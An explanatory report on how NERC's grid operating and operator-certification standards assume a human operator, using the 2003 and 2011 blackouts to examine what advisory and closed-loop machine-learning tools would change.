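# Human operators in NERC's grid operating and personnel standards, and what machine-learning tools change

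## Who runs the grid, and what NERC's rules require of them

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit organisation that writes the reliability rules for the high-voltage electricity network of the continental United States, most Canadian provinces and a small part of Mexico. NERC calls this network the Bulk Electric System (BES), which broadly covers lines and equipment at 100 kilovolts and above and the large generators that feed them. NERC registers organisations for the roles they play in running the BES, and these registered entities must by law follow the standards for their roles.

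Many of the standards deal with control rooms, and their drafters assumed that a trained person there would assess the state of the system, decide what to do and give the orders. Computers have done much of the arithmetic for decades, following rules that engineers wrote and can read. Newer programs, called "learned tools" here and including language models, get their behaviour by fitting a model to data, and nobody can fully predict how they will respond to conditions unlike those in their data. How far they may be used in the operator's work depends on what the standards require of a person, which varies considerably between requirements.

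### An ordinary shift

A large utility or regional grid operator staffs several control room desks day and night. One operator monitors the transmission network, including which lines and transformers are in service, how much power each carries, and the voltage at the substations. Another matches generation to demand, allowing for the power that neighbouring areas have agreed to send or take. Larger control rooms also have a shift supervisor and perhaps separate desks for planned outages or for wind and solar.

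They all work from the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software. Its lowest layer, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects field measurements every few seconds and sends switching commands back. Programs above it combine imperfect measurements into one consistent picture of the network (state estimation) and compute what would overload or fail if a given line or generator were lost (contingency analysis). An alarm list shows whatever has crossed a threshold.

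An operator spends most of a quiet shift on preparation. If a maintenance crew wants a line out of service at nine, the operator checks that the network could withstand a further failure with that line out, opens the breakers through SCADA and tells the crew it can start. When demand rises in the afternoon and voltage sags at one end of the network, the operator switches in a capacitor bank or phones a power plant to have it raise output. The operator cuts back scheduled transfers only if milder steps fall short, and disconnects customers only as a last resort.

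Some grid controls already act without anyone's approval. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants every few seconds to hold the frequency near 60 hertz, and Remedial Action Schemes trip equipment by preset rule when a particular failure occurs. People monitor these systems too. NERC's standard TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*, requires a network's operator to monitor the status of Remedial Action Schemes, as well as the lines and transformers.

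NERC assigns duties to functions and lets companies choose their own job titles. A Transmission Operator runs a local transmission network. A Balancing Authority keeps generation, load and exchanges with neighbours in balance across its area. A Reliability Coordinator has a wide-area view and can direct both. One organisation may hold all three functions, as the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does for most of that state, while a city utility may be only a Transmission Operator. NERC's Glossary defines a System Operator as an individual in a control center who operates the Bulk Electric System (BES), or directs its operation, in real time.

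Under TOP-001-6, a Transmission Operator and a Balancing Authority must each comply with the other's Operating Instructions (commands to change or preserve the state of some part of the BES), so neither simply outranks the other. The exceptions are when compliance is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and whoever cannot comply must tell the sender.

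### Limits, and how long an operator may exceed them

Suppose that 1,350 megawatts flow into a city over two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts indefinitely and 1,200 for a short time. With 675 megawatts on each, nothing is overloaded. But if one line trips, the other has to take all 1,350, which is more than it can bear even briefly. So the operator has to hold the total at or below 1,200 megawatts, and that figure is a System Operating Limit (SOL): a flow, voltage or stability limit within which the system has to run. (A real network has other paths that would pick up part of the flow, which is why engineers need contingency analysis to find the number.)

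If studies show that the second line would also trip, shifting power onto weaker lines across the region that would fail in turn, the same 1,200-megawatt limit becomes an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL), an SOL whose violation could bring instability or cascading outages. Each IROL has a time limit, called Tv, of at most 30 minutes. If the flow passes 1,200 megawatts at 14:00 and Tv is 30 minutes, the operator has until 14:30 to bring it down, probably by raising generation inside the city and lowering it outside.

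Requirement R12 of TOP-001-6 forbids a Transmission Operator to exceed an IROL for a continuous duration longer than Tv. Read literally, this restarts the count whenever the flow dips under the limit for a minute and climbs back. The standard sets no such deadline for an ordinary SOL. Instead, R14 requires the Transmission Operator to initiate its Operating Plan, the set of procedures and tools prepared for such cases, and R15 requires it to tell its Reliability Coordinator what it did. If two parties have different figures for the same limit, the most limiting one applies under R18.

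Before the shift begins, engineers judge whether a limit counts as an IROL. The standards gave no specific list of criteria, according to *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report Evaluates Revised Methods for Establishing IROLs*, from the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), one of the regional bodies that audit compliance. As a result, Reliability Coordinators and planners developed different thresholds, and similar physical conditions could put one control room under a 30-minute deadline and leave another without one. A drafting team set out in late 2015 to clarify the matter but did not at first produce the needed changes. R25 requires each Transmission Operator to use its own Reliability Coordinator's method.

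### Where the rules get their force

Compliance with reliability standards in the United States was largely voluntary until the middle of the 2000s. After the blackout of 14 August 2003, in which the system lost 61,800 megawatts according to Canada's Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference (2015), Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Section 215 (*Electric reliability*, in the U.S. Code) provides for one Electric Reliability Organization to establish and enforce standards, subject to review by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). It covers the "facilities and control systems" necessary for operating an interconnected transmission network, but not local distribution. On its face, "control systems" includes the EMS and any software connected to it.

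FERC certified NERC for the role in 2006. In its implementing rules, FERC (2007) extended its jurisdiction to all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system outside Alaska and Hawaii, including government-owned and cooperative utilities that are exempt from much other federal regulation. The current rules, in the eCFR, define an Interconnection as an area operating in synchrony, where the failure of one component may impair the ability of other operators to keep their own facilities reliable, which is why the rules have to cover all of these parties.

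NERC's drafting teams write a standard, its Board of Trustees adopts it, and NERC then petitions FERC for approval. FERC can approve the text, send it back or order NERC to address a subject, but it does not draft standards. Its approval covers more than a standard's requirements. When FERC approved eleven cyber-security standards in March 2026, its order in the Federal Register (2026) also included their risk factors, severity levels, implementation plans and effective dates. Definitions need FERC's approval too. According to a February 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), NERC was seeking approval of a new Glossary entry for "distributed energy resource". NERC would also need FERC's approval to let a program count as a System Operator.

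Regional Entities such as MRO and ReliabilityFirst do most of the auditing, since NERC delegates monitoring and enforcement to them in their regions. The compliance section of TOP-001-6 names the enforcement authority as NERC, the Regional Entity, or another body that a government designates.

In Canada, electricity is chiefly a provincial responsibility. Eight provinces make the standards mandatory, sometimes in modified form, and in most of them the provincial regulator has the final say on enforcement, according to NERC's *North America*. Provinces also recognize NERC as the standards body individually, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Canada's Electric Reliability Framework*. Ontario's grid operator, the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), enforces the standards through its Market Rules (IESO's *Reliability Standards Framework*). In Manitoba and Saskatchewan, MRO has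 much the same role as in the United States, according to MRO's *Reliability Standards*.

As a result, the same standard can take effect at different times in neighbouring jurisdictions. TOP-003-7, which covers the data that grid operators collect from other companies, took effect in the United States on 1 October 2026 (ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026*, 2026). Ontario's date is 1 January 2027 (IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026*). Quebec's regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, set 1 October 2027 by its own decision (Régie de l'énergie's *Reliability Standards effective at a future date*). A supplier that sells one control-room tool on both sides of the border cannot assume that its customers are working under the same version.

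### How a standard is built

TOP-001-6 is the sixth version of the first standard in NERC's transmission operations series. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2025), a paperwork record, still listed it as unchanged in November 2025. Its first requirement, R1, is short and has all the parts of a requirement.

| Part | Its purpose | In TOP-001-6, R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | States the duty and who bears it | Each Transmission Operator must act to maintain the reliability of its area, by its own actions or by Operating Instructions |
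| Violation Risk Factor | Grades the harm that a breach could do to the grid | High |
| Time Horizon | Places the duty in time | Same-day and real-time operations |
| Measure (M1) | Describes the evidence of compliance | Dated operator logs, time-stamped voice recordings or transcripts, electronic communications, or equivalent documentation |
| Violation Severity Level | Grades how far the entity fell short | Severe only: it failed to act |

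A requirement's risk factor, such as High, stays the same however slight the violation, while the severity level depends on the particular violation. R1 has no degrees of severity, because an entity either acted or it did not. R13 requires a Real-time Assessment (an evaluation of present conditions and of what the next failure would do) at least every 30 minutes. In any sample day, the severity level is Lower for one missed half-hour, Moderate for two, High for three, and Severe for four or more.

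NERC supplements these parts with a Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet (RSAW), which sets out, requirement by requirement, what evidence an auditor will look at and how to assess it. New and revised standards get new worksheets; ReliabilityFirst announced five in its May 2026 letter, including one for TOP-003-7. An RSAW is guidance, and the standard prevails where the two differ. It still matters a lot in practice because people preparing for an audit read it to learn what the auditor will ask for.

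For R1, an entity must keep its evidence for the current calendar year and the previous one, but it may discard operator logs and voice recordings after 90 days. It need keep evidence of the half-hourly assessments for only a rolling 30 days, but must keep evidence of any occasion when it exceeded an IROL and its Tv for three years. If the last audit was longer ago than the retention period, the auditor may ask for other proof covering the gap. These retention rules do not mention a program's version or what it recommended at a given minute, so an organisation that wanted to show later why its operator followed a machine-learning tool would have to decide for itself to keep those records.

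### What it means to say that a rule assumes a human operator

The phrase "human-operator assumption" covers three separate things, and each would take a different kind of change to remove.

The wording of a requirement may assume a human operator. R16 requires each Transmission Operator to give its System Operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of its telemetering, control and assessment equipment, so that nobody can take the EMS down for an update while the operator needs it. R17 does the same for Balancing Authorities. Because the definition of a System Operator is limited to individuals, a company that gave this authority to a program instead would violate the requirement, even if the program made sensible decisions. Changing that would require amending the standard or the Glossary.

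The assumption of a human operator may instead come from the evidence the standard asks for. R1 puts its duty on the Transmission Operator, which is an organisation, and "its own actions", read plainly, could include a breaker opened by the organisation's software. M1 is where a person is assumed, because its list of evidence includes logs written by an operator and recordings of an operator's voice. But that list is open-ended and also includes "equivalent documentation". A company whose software had done the work would have to persuade an auditor that a software log is equivalent, and the auditor could agree without any change to the standard.

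A requirement may call for judgment even where neither its wording nor the evidence it accepts points to a person. R8 requires a Transmission Operator to tell its Reliability Coordinator and affected neighbours about operations that result in an Emergency or could do so. An automated message might well serve as proof of compliance, since the Measure accepts electronic communications. But a person or a tool must first judge whether a planned operation could result in an Emergency, and the standard gives no formula for that. A machine-learning tool could perhaps do this well, but the standard's only test of that is the general one of whether the warning went out when it should have.

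In some places the assumption is weak or missing. R13 requires the Transmission Operator to "ensure" that an assessment is performed, and its Measure accepts computer logs that show the times. For R10, on monitoring, SCADA data and computer printouts are acceptable evidence. R14 goes further, listing the settings of automatically switched equipment and voltage control devices as possible evidence that a Transmission Operator initiated its Operating Plan. So the drafters did not object to automatic action as such. The explanatory text at the end of the standard describes an Operating Plan as a collection of procedures and automated software systems at the operator's disposal. This is consistent with the other provisions, which allow for automation that an engineer has set in advance and a person can draw on.

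### Three modes of operation

NERC's November 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time system operations distinguishes three modes for such software: decision support, co-pilot and active control. For the two lines into the city, a decision-support tool might forecast at 13:40 that the flow will pass 1,200 megawatts by 14:00, and leave the rest to the operator. A co-pilot might also propose generating 200 megawatts more at a plant inside the city and 200 less at one outside, which the operator could accept, change or refuse. An active-control tool would send the new set-points itself.

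For the standards, the most important distinction between tools is whether a person approves each action. Advisory tools, which include all decision support, inform or recommend while a person acts. Closed-loop tools, which include active control, act on the grid without a person approving each action.

Co-pilots are harder to classify. A co-pilot is advisory if it takes no action until the operator accepts its proposal. One that carries out its proposal unless the operator objects within sixty seconds belongs with the closed-loop tools, whatever its supplier calls it, because it can act while the operator is on the telephone about something else. The two versions may look identical on the screen.

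In their own publications, grid operators are mostly interested in advisory tools. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision support that gives real-time operators insights and recommendations so they can make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments. It discusses what such systems can do but does not report results from ERCOT's own operating desks.

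If a learned tool running in closed loop opened a line, that could plausibly count under R1 as the Transmission Operator's own action, with the tool's log as the equivalent documentation. But the tool could not use R1's other option, issuing an Operating Instruction, to order a power plant to raise output, because by definition only operating personnel can issue one.

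## Why the rules insist on an aware operator: the blackouts of 2003 and 2011

Much of what NERC now requires of control rooms goes back to two blackouts in which, according to investigators, operators lacked situational awareness. This means knowing the present state of the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, a utility's alarm software stopped working and its operators did not realise it for almost an hour and a half. In the California desert on 8 September 2011, another utility's software had correctly predicted that the failure of one transformer would overload its twin, but the operator was not looking at the result.

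### 14 August 2003: an afternoon without alarms

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran the network around Cleveland and Akron, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran the neighboring network. FirstEnergy's Reliability Coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), while AEP's was PJM, a grid operator further east. By 15:00 FirstEnergy was serving about 12,080 megawatts of load and importing about a fifth of it, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). It had lost a 597-megawatt generator, Eastlake 5, at 13:31, and nobody in its control room ran a contingency analysis to see what further loss the network could withstand.

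MISO could not warn FirstEnergy because its state estimator had been out of use since 12:15. One line's status did not reach the program automatically, so the modelled network did not match the measured flows and the program could not find a solution. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the line's status by hand, got a good solution at 13:00 and went to lunch without switching the timer back on. The omission was discovered at about 14:40. By then a tree had put another line, Stuart–Atlanta, out of service in a neighbouring area, and its status did not reach the program either. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly told an engineer that the line was in service. MISO did not ring PJM to check until about 15:29. Its tools were back in full automatic use at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

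FirstEnergy's alarms stopped shortly after 14:14. The program that processed them stalled on one event, and new inputs piled up behind it until they overflowed. The rest of the EMS kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP. The EMS had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. At 14:41 the server hosting the alarm program failed. The program, still stalled, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

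Both server failures triggered pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that every expected process was running and believed they had fixed the fault. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming in. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. The pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line.

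Three 345-kilovolt lines then failed within 36 minutes, each because a tree had grown into it. Harding–Chamberlin failed at 15:05:41, while carrying only 44% of its rated load, Hanna–Juniper at 15:32:03, and Star–South Canton at 15:41:35. After the first line failed, the network could no longer survive every possible next failure, and NERC's operating policy gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this. The second line failed after 26 minutes. FirstEnergy's operators did not know they had a deadline, and the investigators found no evidence in the logs or transcripts that the operators learned of the first failure before the blackout was over.

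MISO received the signal that breakers had opened on the Harding–Chamberlin line. But its system showed this as a change in breaker status, and an operator had to look up which line the breakers belonged to. MISO discovered the trip when it reviewed the breaker log that evening.

### The phone calls

People outside FirstEnergy's control room kept calling with information its operators lacked. At 14:32 AEP called to say that Star–South Canton, a line the two companies shared, had tripped at 14:27 and closed again. FirstEnergy had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 to say the substation had confirmed the trip, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP dismissed its own substation's record as a fluke.

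More calls came after 15:30. The Mansfield power plant reported voltage spikes, and FirstEnergy's control center in Reading, Pennsylvania, asked whether something had happened near the Perry nuclear plant. Perry's operator called three times, and by 15:46 he was warning that the unit was close to tripping. MISO called about an overload at 15:36. A tree-trimming crew had seen a line fault against a tree but named the wrong line, and the operator who checked that line found power flowing on it. One FirstEnergy operator concluded that the trouble had to be in the local distribution network or "somebody else's problem".

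The operators could easily have checked the calls, because the breaker positions were in the EMS all along. When an operator finally compared AEP's report with those positions, at about 15:45, the two matched. Until then, the operators had checked each call against an alarm list that had been frozen since 14:14, and had taken the absence of an alarm as evidence that the caller was mistaken.

FirstEnergy's operators also did not share what they heard with one another, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force named as the most critical reason they were slow to put the clues together. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operators, each kept a separate handwritten log, and the company had no set procedure for briefing the next shift. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that something was "seriously sick", but there is no sign that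 he then told the colleagues around him.

### The cascade, and the load that nobody shed

With three large lines gone, power for Cleveland and Akron shifted onto the 138-kilovolt network underneath. Sixteen of that network's lines eventually failed, starting at 15:39, and cut off about 600 megawatts of customer demand. At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line tripped because its relays registered the heavy flow and low voltage as a short circuit. The Task Force treated this as the point after which cutting demand could no longer have stopped the cascade. At 16:10:45 the Northeast separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. An estimated 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power, and some parts of the United States did not get it back for four days.

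The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have averted the blackout. A smaller cut before 15:41 would probably have saved that line. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers and, under NERC's policies, the responsibility to do so. But they had no automatic scheme for doing it and could open few customer breakers remotely.

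AEP and PJM did see an overload, on Star–South Canton, and began arranging a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power transfers. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect and seldom exceed 50 megawatts. The line tripped while they were still working out why so much relief was needed. The investigators found that scheduled transfers contributed little to the overload, so even the full cut would hardly have reduced it.

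### What became of the 2004 recommendations

The Task Force made 46 recommendations, according to *A Little Premature?*, a commentary by the economists Giberson and Kiesling. The first priority was to make the rules mandatory, which Congress did in 2005. Several other recommendations dealt with the operator's job.

| Subject | What went wrong in 2003 | Recommendation | Closest counterpart in today's standards |
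|---|---|---|---|
| Training | FirstEnergy's operators learned on the job, with no simulator and no formal preparation for emergencies | 19 | PER-003 (certificates) and PER-005 (training) |
| Tools | Alarms failed unnoticed, and nobody consulted the contingency analysis | 22 | The half-hourly assessment in TOP-001 and IRO-008; checks on data, analysis and alarms in TOP-010 and IRO-018 |
| Authority | Nobody declared an emergency, and MISO issued no directives | 20 | TOP-001 R1 for Transmission Operators; IRO-001 for Reliability Coordinators |
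| Communication | Operators did not share clues or alert their neighbours | 26 | COM-002 (how to give and confirm orders); the duty to warn in TOP-001 R8 |
| Computer support | Staff worked on the servers without telling the control room | 33 | TOP-001 R16 and R17 (operators approve outages of their own tools) |

The table pairs items by subject, and its standards seldom descend directly from the items they are paired with. NERC later converted its 2003 operating policies into standards. FERC approved the first mandatory set in 2007, and drafting teams have since rewritten most of the standards in the table.

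The training recommendation addressed a weakness in certification. The operators involved at FirstEnergy and MISO all held NERC certificates, but the examination had not prepared them for the blackout. The Task Force noted that certification covered basic operations and offered little insight into emergencies. The present standards therefore treat the certificate and the employer's training as separate duties.

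FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to act but did not know they needed to use it. MISO's authority was less clear. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, so MISO lacked the formal authority that NERC's policy expected a coordinator to have. The Task Force held that MISO should have issued directives anyway. Its Recommendation 8 urged legislators and regulators to protect operators from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines. A NERC standard could not grant that protection, which matters to anyone who disconnects a city on information that may turn out to be wrong.

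ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reported that the Task Force had reviewed earlier outages and found their causes "strikingly similar" to those of 2003. The next big blackout came in 2011, when mandatory standards were in force. FERC and NERC (2012) named inadequate planning and inadequate situational awareness as its main causes and pointed out that both had also been causes in 2003.

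### 8 September 2011: eleven minutes

Three routes carried power into the San Diego area. The southern route was a chain of 500-kilovolt lines from Arizona. The northern route, called Path 44, was five 230-kilovolt lines from the San Onofre nuclear plant. Between them was a weaker network of 92-, 161- and 230-kilovolt lines, operated by the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility serving the desert valleys, and a federal power agency. Because the three routes ran electrically in parallel, if one stopped carrying power, its share shifted immediately to the other two.

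That afternoon a technician for Arizona Public Service, the utility at the Arizona end of the southern route, was isolating a piece of equipment at the North Gila substation. He had a written switching order and had read it back step by step to the system operator. While trying to arrange help for a later step, he wrote the completion time of step 6 on the line for step 8, then resumed at step 9. Step 8 would have diverted the current around the switch he now began to open. The switch arced, and the protection system disconnected the 500-kilovolt Hassayampa–North Gila line, as it should have.

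NERC's standards require the system to withstand the loss of any single element, so losing one line should not cause a blackout. But a protection scheme at San Onofre was set to cut San Diego off from the north if the current on Path 44 stayed above 8,000 amps. The FERC and NERC timeline shows the current rising toward that level.

| Time (Pacific) | Event | Approximate current on Path 44 afterwards (amps) |
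|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Imperial's two Coachella Valley transformers trip on overload | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | Imperial's Ramon transformer trips; 444 megawatts of its load follows within about 90 seconds | 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers trip at Gila, Yucca and Pilot Knob, and a small plant at Yuma | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | El Centro–Pilot Knob line trips | 8,400 |
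| 15:37:58 | An automatic scheme trips 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme trips the line between Imperial and San Diego | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts San Diego off from the north | (separated) |
| 15:38:38 | San Diego, Baja California and Yuma are all dark | |

About 2.7 million customers lost power. Each customer is one meter, so the number of people was larger. San Diego Gas & Electric lost 4,293 megawatts and about 1.4 million customers, and Mexico's state utility lost 2,150 megawatts and 1.1 million customers in Baja California. Imperial lost 929 megawatts and Arizona Public Service lost 389. Restoring all of San Diego's load took 12 hours.

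### Failures the day before, and failures on the day

The gaps in the operators' understanding came mostly from poor planning. Arizona Public Service did no next-day studies. It worked from seasonal studies and a manual of prepared contingencies, and the manual did not account for the generators out for maintenance that week. Imperial's policy was to run a study for every day, but between April and October 2011 it averaged no more than two a week and otherwise referred to old results.

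Imperial also modeled the networks around it using a standard summer-peak case, which included more than 1,000 megawatts of nearby generation that was not available on 8 September. Over 600 megawatts of that was a plant in Mexico that was down for maintenance. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which balances most of the state's grid, had posted the outage on its public website, and the western Reliability Coordinator also knew of it, but Imperial did not. Its study for the day therefore did not show that losing the Arizona line would push the Coachella Valley transformers to their trip point.

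Other companies left those transformers out of their studies because of their voltage. The transformers step 230 kilovolts down to 92, and neither Imperial nor its neighbours counted them as part of the Bulk Electric System, although earlier studies had indicated that they affected it. No one had studied how the San Onofre scheme, which had never operated before, would affect neighbouring systems, even though it could black out San Diego by itself.

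Some of the real-time failures happened while good tools were running. Forty-four minutes before the Arizona line tripped, Imperial's contingency analysis showed that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other past its trip point. The operator was not monitoring the results, because he did not keep the display open and the program's alarms made no sound. If he had reduced the load on the transformers then, he could have made what followed less severe. Imperial has since required its operators to keep the display open at all times.

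Other operators lacked the tools or data they needed. Operators at Arizona Public Service told CAISO and the Reliability Coordinator that the line would be back within minutes. They could not see that the voltage phase angles at its two ends differed by more than 60 degrees, the limit for closing the breakers. The Reliability Coordinator's operator noticed the Coachella Valley transformers trip but was waiting for the Arizona line to return, and the office issued no directives during the 11-minute disturbance.

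CAISO's operators saw Path 44 go over its 2,500-megawatt rating and believed they had 30 minutes to bring it back. No one had put the 8,000-amp trigger on a screen or set an alarm for it, so CAISO called up generators that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. San Diego Gas & Electric estimated it could have shed about 240 megawatts in two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to.

### How the TOP and IRO standards changed

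The joint inquiry looked for causes and left possible violations to others, and penalties came separately. It made 27 recommendations, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*. WECC, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, is the Regional Entity for the western grid and was also its Reliability Coordinator at the time. In July 2012, NERC's chief executive, Gerry Cauley, wrote to WECC with eight broader concerns.

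NERC was already revising its transmission operations (TOP) and reliability coordination (IRO) standards. In late 2013, FERC proposed sending the drafts back. NERC reworked them in light of the 2011 findings, and FERC approved a new set in November 2015. Several of its provisions correspond closely to what had gone wrong.

TOP-002 requires each Transmission Operator to have an analysis of the next day's operation and to give its resulting plans to its Reliability Coordinator. The Glossary now lists what this analysis must reflect, including outages of generators and lines and any known limits on phase angle. IRO-017 requires each Reliability Coordinator to run a process for coordinating planned outages, which would have covered the plant in Mexico. TOP-003 lets a Transmission Operator specify the data it needs from others, including data on external networks and on equipment outside the BES.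 In 2012, by contrast, fewer than 30 of roughly 100 western organisations had signed the confidentiality agreement that the Reliability Coordinator had drafted for sharing such data.

The standards came to require real-time awareness in the form of an assessment every half hour. FERC was not satisfied with how the 2015 text treated lower-voltage equipment and told NERC to add it, so R10 of TOP-001 now requires a Transmission Operator to monitor the non-BES facilities it has identified as necessary. A voltage threshold alone would have missed the Coachella Valley transformers. The BES definition that NERC proposed in January 2012 includes a transformer only if its input side and at least one output side operate at 100 kilovolts or more, and the output side of those transformers operates at 92.

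The weak point is the phrase "identified as necessary", because someone at the company still has to recognize that a 92-kilovolt transformer matters. Arizona Public Service maintained after the blackout that its seasonal studies had been sufficient. An auditor can check that a company has listed what it considers necessary much more easily than whether the list omits an important transformer.

### What the two blackouts imply for a learned tool

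FirstEnergy's failure is most relevant to tools that alert operators only when something is wrong. When such a tool gives no alert, an operator cannot tell whether the network is normal or the program has failed. Checking that the program is running is not enough, because FirstEnergy's computer staff did check and the frozen process passed. A better test is to feed in an artificial event and confirm that the warning reaches the operator's desk. A backup can also fail in the same way as the original. FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the stalled program and went down too, and two copies of one machine-learning model, given the same measurements, would probably make the same mistakes.

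A learned tool can also fail while still producing fresh, plausible output, which is harder to notice than no output. FirstEnergy's flat-lined charts were a crude version of this failure. In 2011, the meters on Imperial's transformers went past the top of their scale three seconds after the Arizona line tripped, and from then on neither Imperial nor the Reliability Coordinator had accurate readings of the loading that mattered most. A model fed those readings would have kept giving advice based on understated loading.

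Better software could plausibly have helped in Ohio. The EMS had valid breaker data the whole time, and a separate program reading it could have confirmed AEP's call within seconds. But this would have helped only if the operators were willing to weigh a phone report against what their screens showed. FirstEnergy's operators trusted their tool over several independent reports, and an advisory tool that is usually right would strengthen that habit. Control rooms would do well to test a tool when two outside reports contradict it.

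Imperial's prediction was right but no one read it, so a more accurate one would have changed nothing. An advisory tool in that position depends on someone who has a duty to look at its output and knows what to do about it.

A tool trained on the region's operating history would have had accuracy problems. The Arizona line had tripped several times before, most recently on 7 July 2011, without causing a cascade, so a model fitted to those records could reasonably have rated its loss as harmless. The records would also have contained no example of the San Onofre scheme operating. Engineers can fill such gaps with simulated events, but simulations built on the companies' own 2011 studies would have repeated the omissions in those studies.

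The case for letting a tool act by itself rests on the last half-minute before the 2011 blackout. FERC and NERC judged that once the El Centro–Pilot Knob line had tripped, no operator could have acted quickly enough to save Path 44. Software did act in that time. The protection scheme on the line between Imperial and San Diego worked as designed, tripping 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico to protect a transformer, and this raised the current on Path 44 by about 1,100 amps. In the inquiry's simulation, tripping only the line would have left the current at about 7,730 amps, below the level that triggered the San Onofre scheme, and San Diego would probably have kept its power. Each scheme followed a fixed rule that an engineer could read, but nobody had studied the two together. That study would be harder with a closed-loop learned tool, which has no such rule to read.

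## Staffing an operating position: certification under PER-003

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard, PER-003-2, requires anyone who staffs an operating position at a Reliability Coordinator, Transmission Operator or Balancing Authority to hold a valid NERC certificate. It has a separate requirement for each of the three functions, which lists the accepted certificates. FERC approved the standard in November 2018, and it still appears to be the current version.

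### Which desks count, and who may sit at them

A city utility that is both a Transmission Operator and a Balancing Authority might have a transmission desk, a balancing desk, a shift supervisor and an outage planner in its control room. PER-003-2 applies to "Real-time operating positions" that perform reliability-related tasks, but it doesn't list those tasks, so the shift manager has to. The task list the utility compiles for training under another standard, PER-005, is an obvious starting point.

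The transmission and balancing desks clearly count as operating positions. The supervisor counts if they can overrule the desks or order switching, because they are directing the grid's operation. The outage planner probably does not count while arranging next month's maintenance, but would if they also released lines to work crews during the shift.

NERC issues four certificates, and the manager has to match them to the desks.

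| Certificate | Reliability Coordinator desk | Transmission Operator desk | Balancing Authority desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balancing, Interchange and Transmission Operator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission Operator | No | Yes | No |
| Balancing and Interchange Operator | No | No | Yes |

("Transmission Operator" is confusingly the name of both a type of organisation and a certificate that a person holds.)

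If the manager wants one person to cover both desks on quiet nights, that person needs one of the top two certificates in the table.

Each requirement lists the areas in which the operator must have shown minimum competency. Transmission desks have five: transmission operations, emergency preparedness, system operations, protection and control, and voltage. Balancing desks have four: balancing, emergency preparedness, system operations, and the scheduling of interchange with neighbours. The eight areas for a Reliability Coordinator combine these and add the coordination of reliability across the Interconnection. The standard lists the areas because FERC told NERC to state the minimum competencies when FERC approved the original PER-003 in March 2007, in an order that the Federal Register describes.

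### The evidence, and why every breach is Severe

An auditor asks for a list of operating positions, a list of the operators assigned to them, each operator's certificate (or its number and expiry date), and work schedules or logs showing who worked where. None of this evidence covers the software at the desk. The company must keep the evidence for three years or since its last audit, whichever is longer. Many operating logs and voice recordings need to be kept for only 90 days, so an auditor looking into an incident two years later could establish who was at the balancing desk and that their certificate was valid, but perhaps not what they did there.

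All three requirements carry a High risk factor and, like R1 of TOP-001, have only one severity level, Severe. A single uncertified shift at one desk is therefore rated as severe as a month of them. Several companies objected when NERC consulted on the previous version in 2009. According to NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Operating Personnel Credentials Standard*, the drafting team kept the single level because it met NERC's and FERC's guidelines.

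The team also removed an exception in the original standard that let someone without a certificate operate the system during an emergency while staff moved from the main control center to the backup. Several companies wanted to keep it, but the team thought companies might rely on exceptions when they were not justified. It expected auditors to take abnormal conditions into account and to penalise only where the situation warranted it. A company therefore cannot plan to leave a closed-loop tool running the system unattended while its operators travel to the backup center, and would depend on the auditors' leniency if it did.

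### The exam, and what a pass does not show

Each certificate has its own exam. According to NERC, a working group of certified operators develops and maintains the exams with help from test-design consultants. The content outlines in NERC's *One-Stop Shop (System Operators Certification and Credential Maintenance Program)* date from June 2023.

Early versions of the exam mostly tested whether candidates remembered NERC's operating policies. By 2010, more questions asked them to apply their knowledge to an operating scenario. The emergencies section of the Reliability exam at that time had 35 questions, of which 7 tested recall, 21 application and 7 analysis. The change partly addressed criticism of certification made after the 2003 blackout.

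Several commenters still argued that a certificate could not guarantee competence. The drafting team agreed that "no paper-and-pencil test" could accurately assess the competence the job requires, and left the rest to the employer's training under PER-005. Manitoba Hydro, one of the utilities that commented, had defined competency as a combination of knowledge, skills and behavior, and pointed out that the standard had no measure for skills or behavior.

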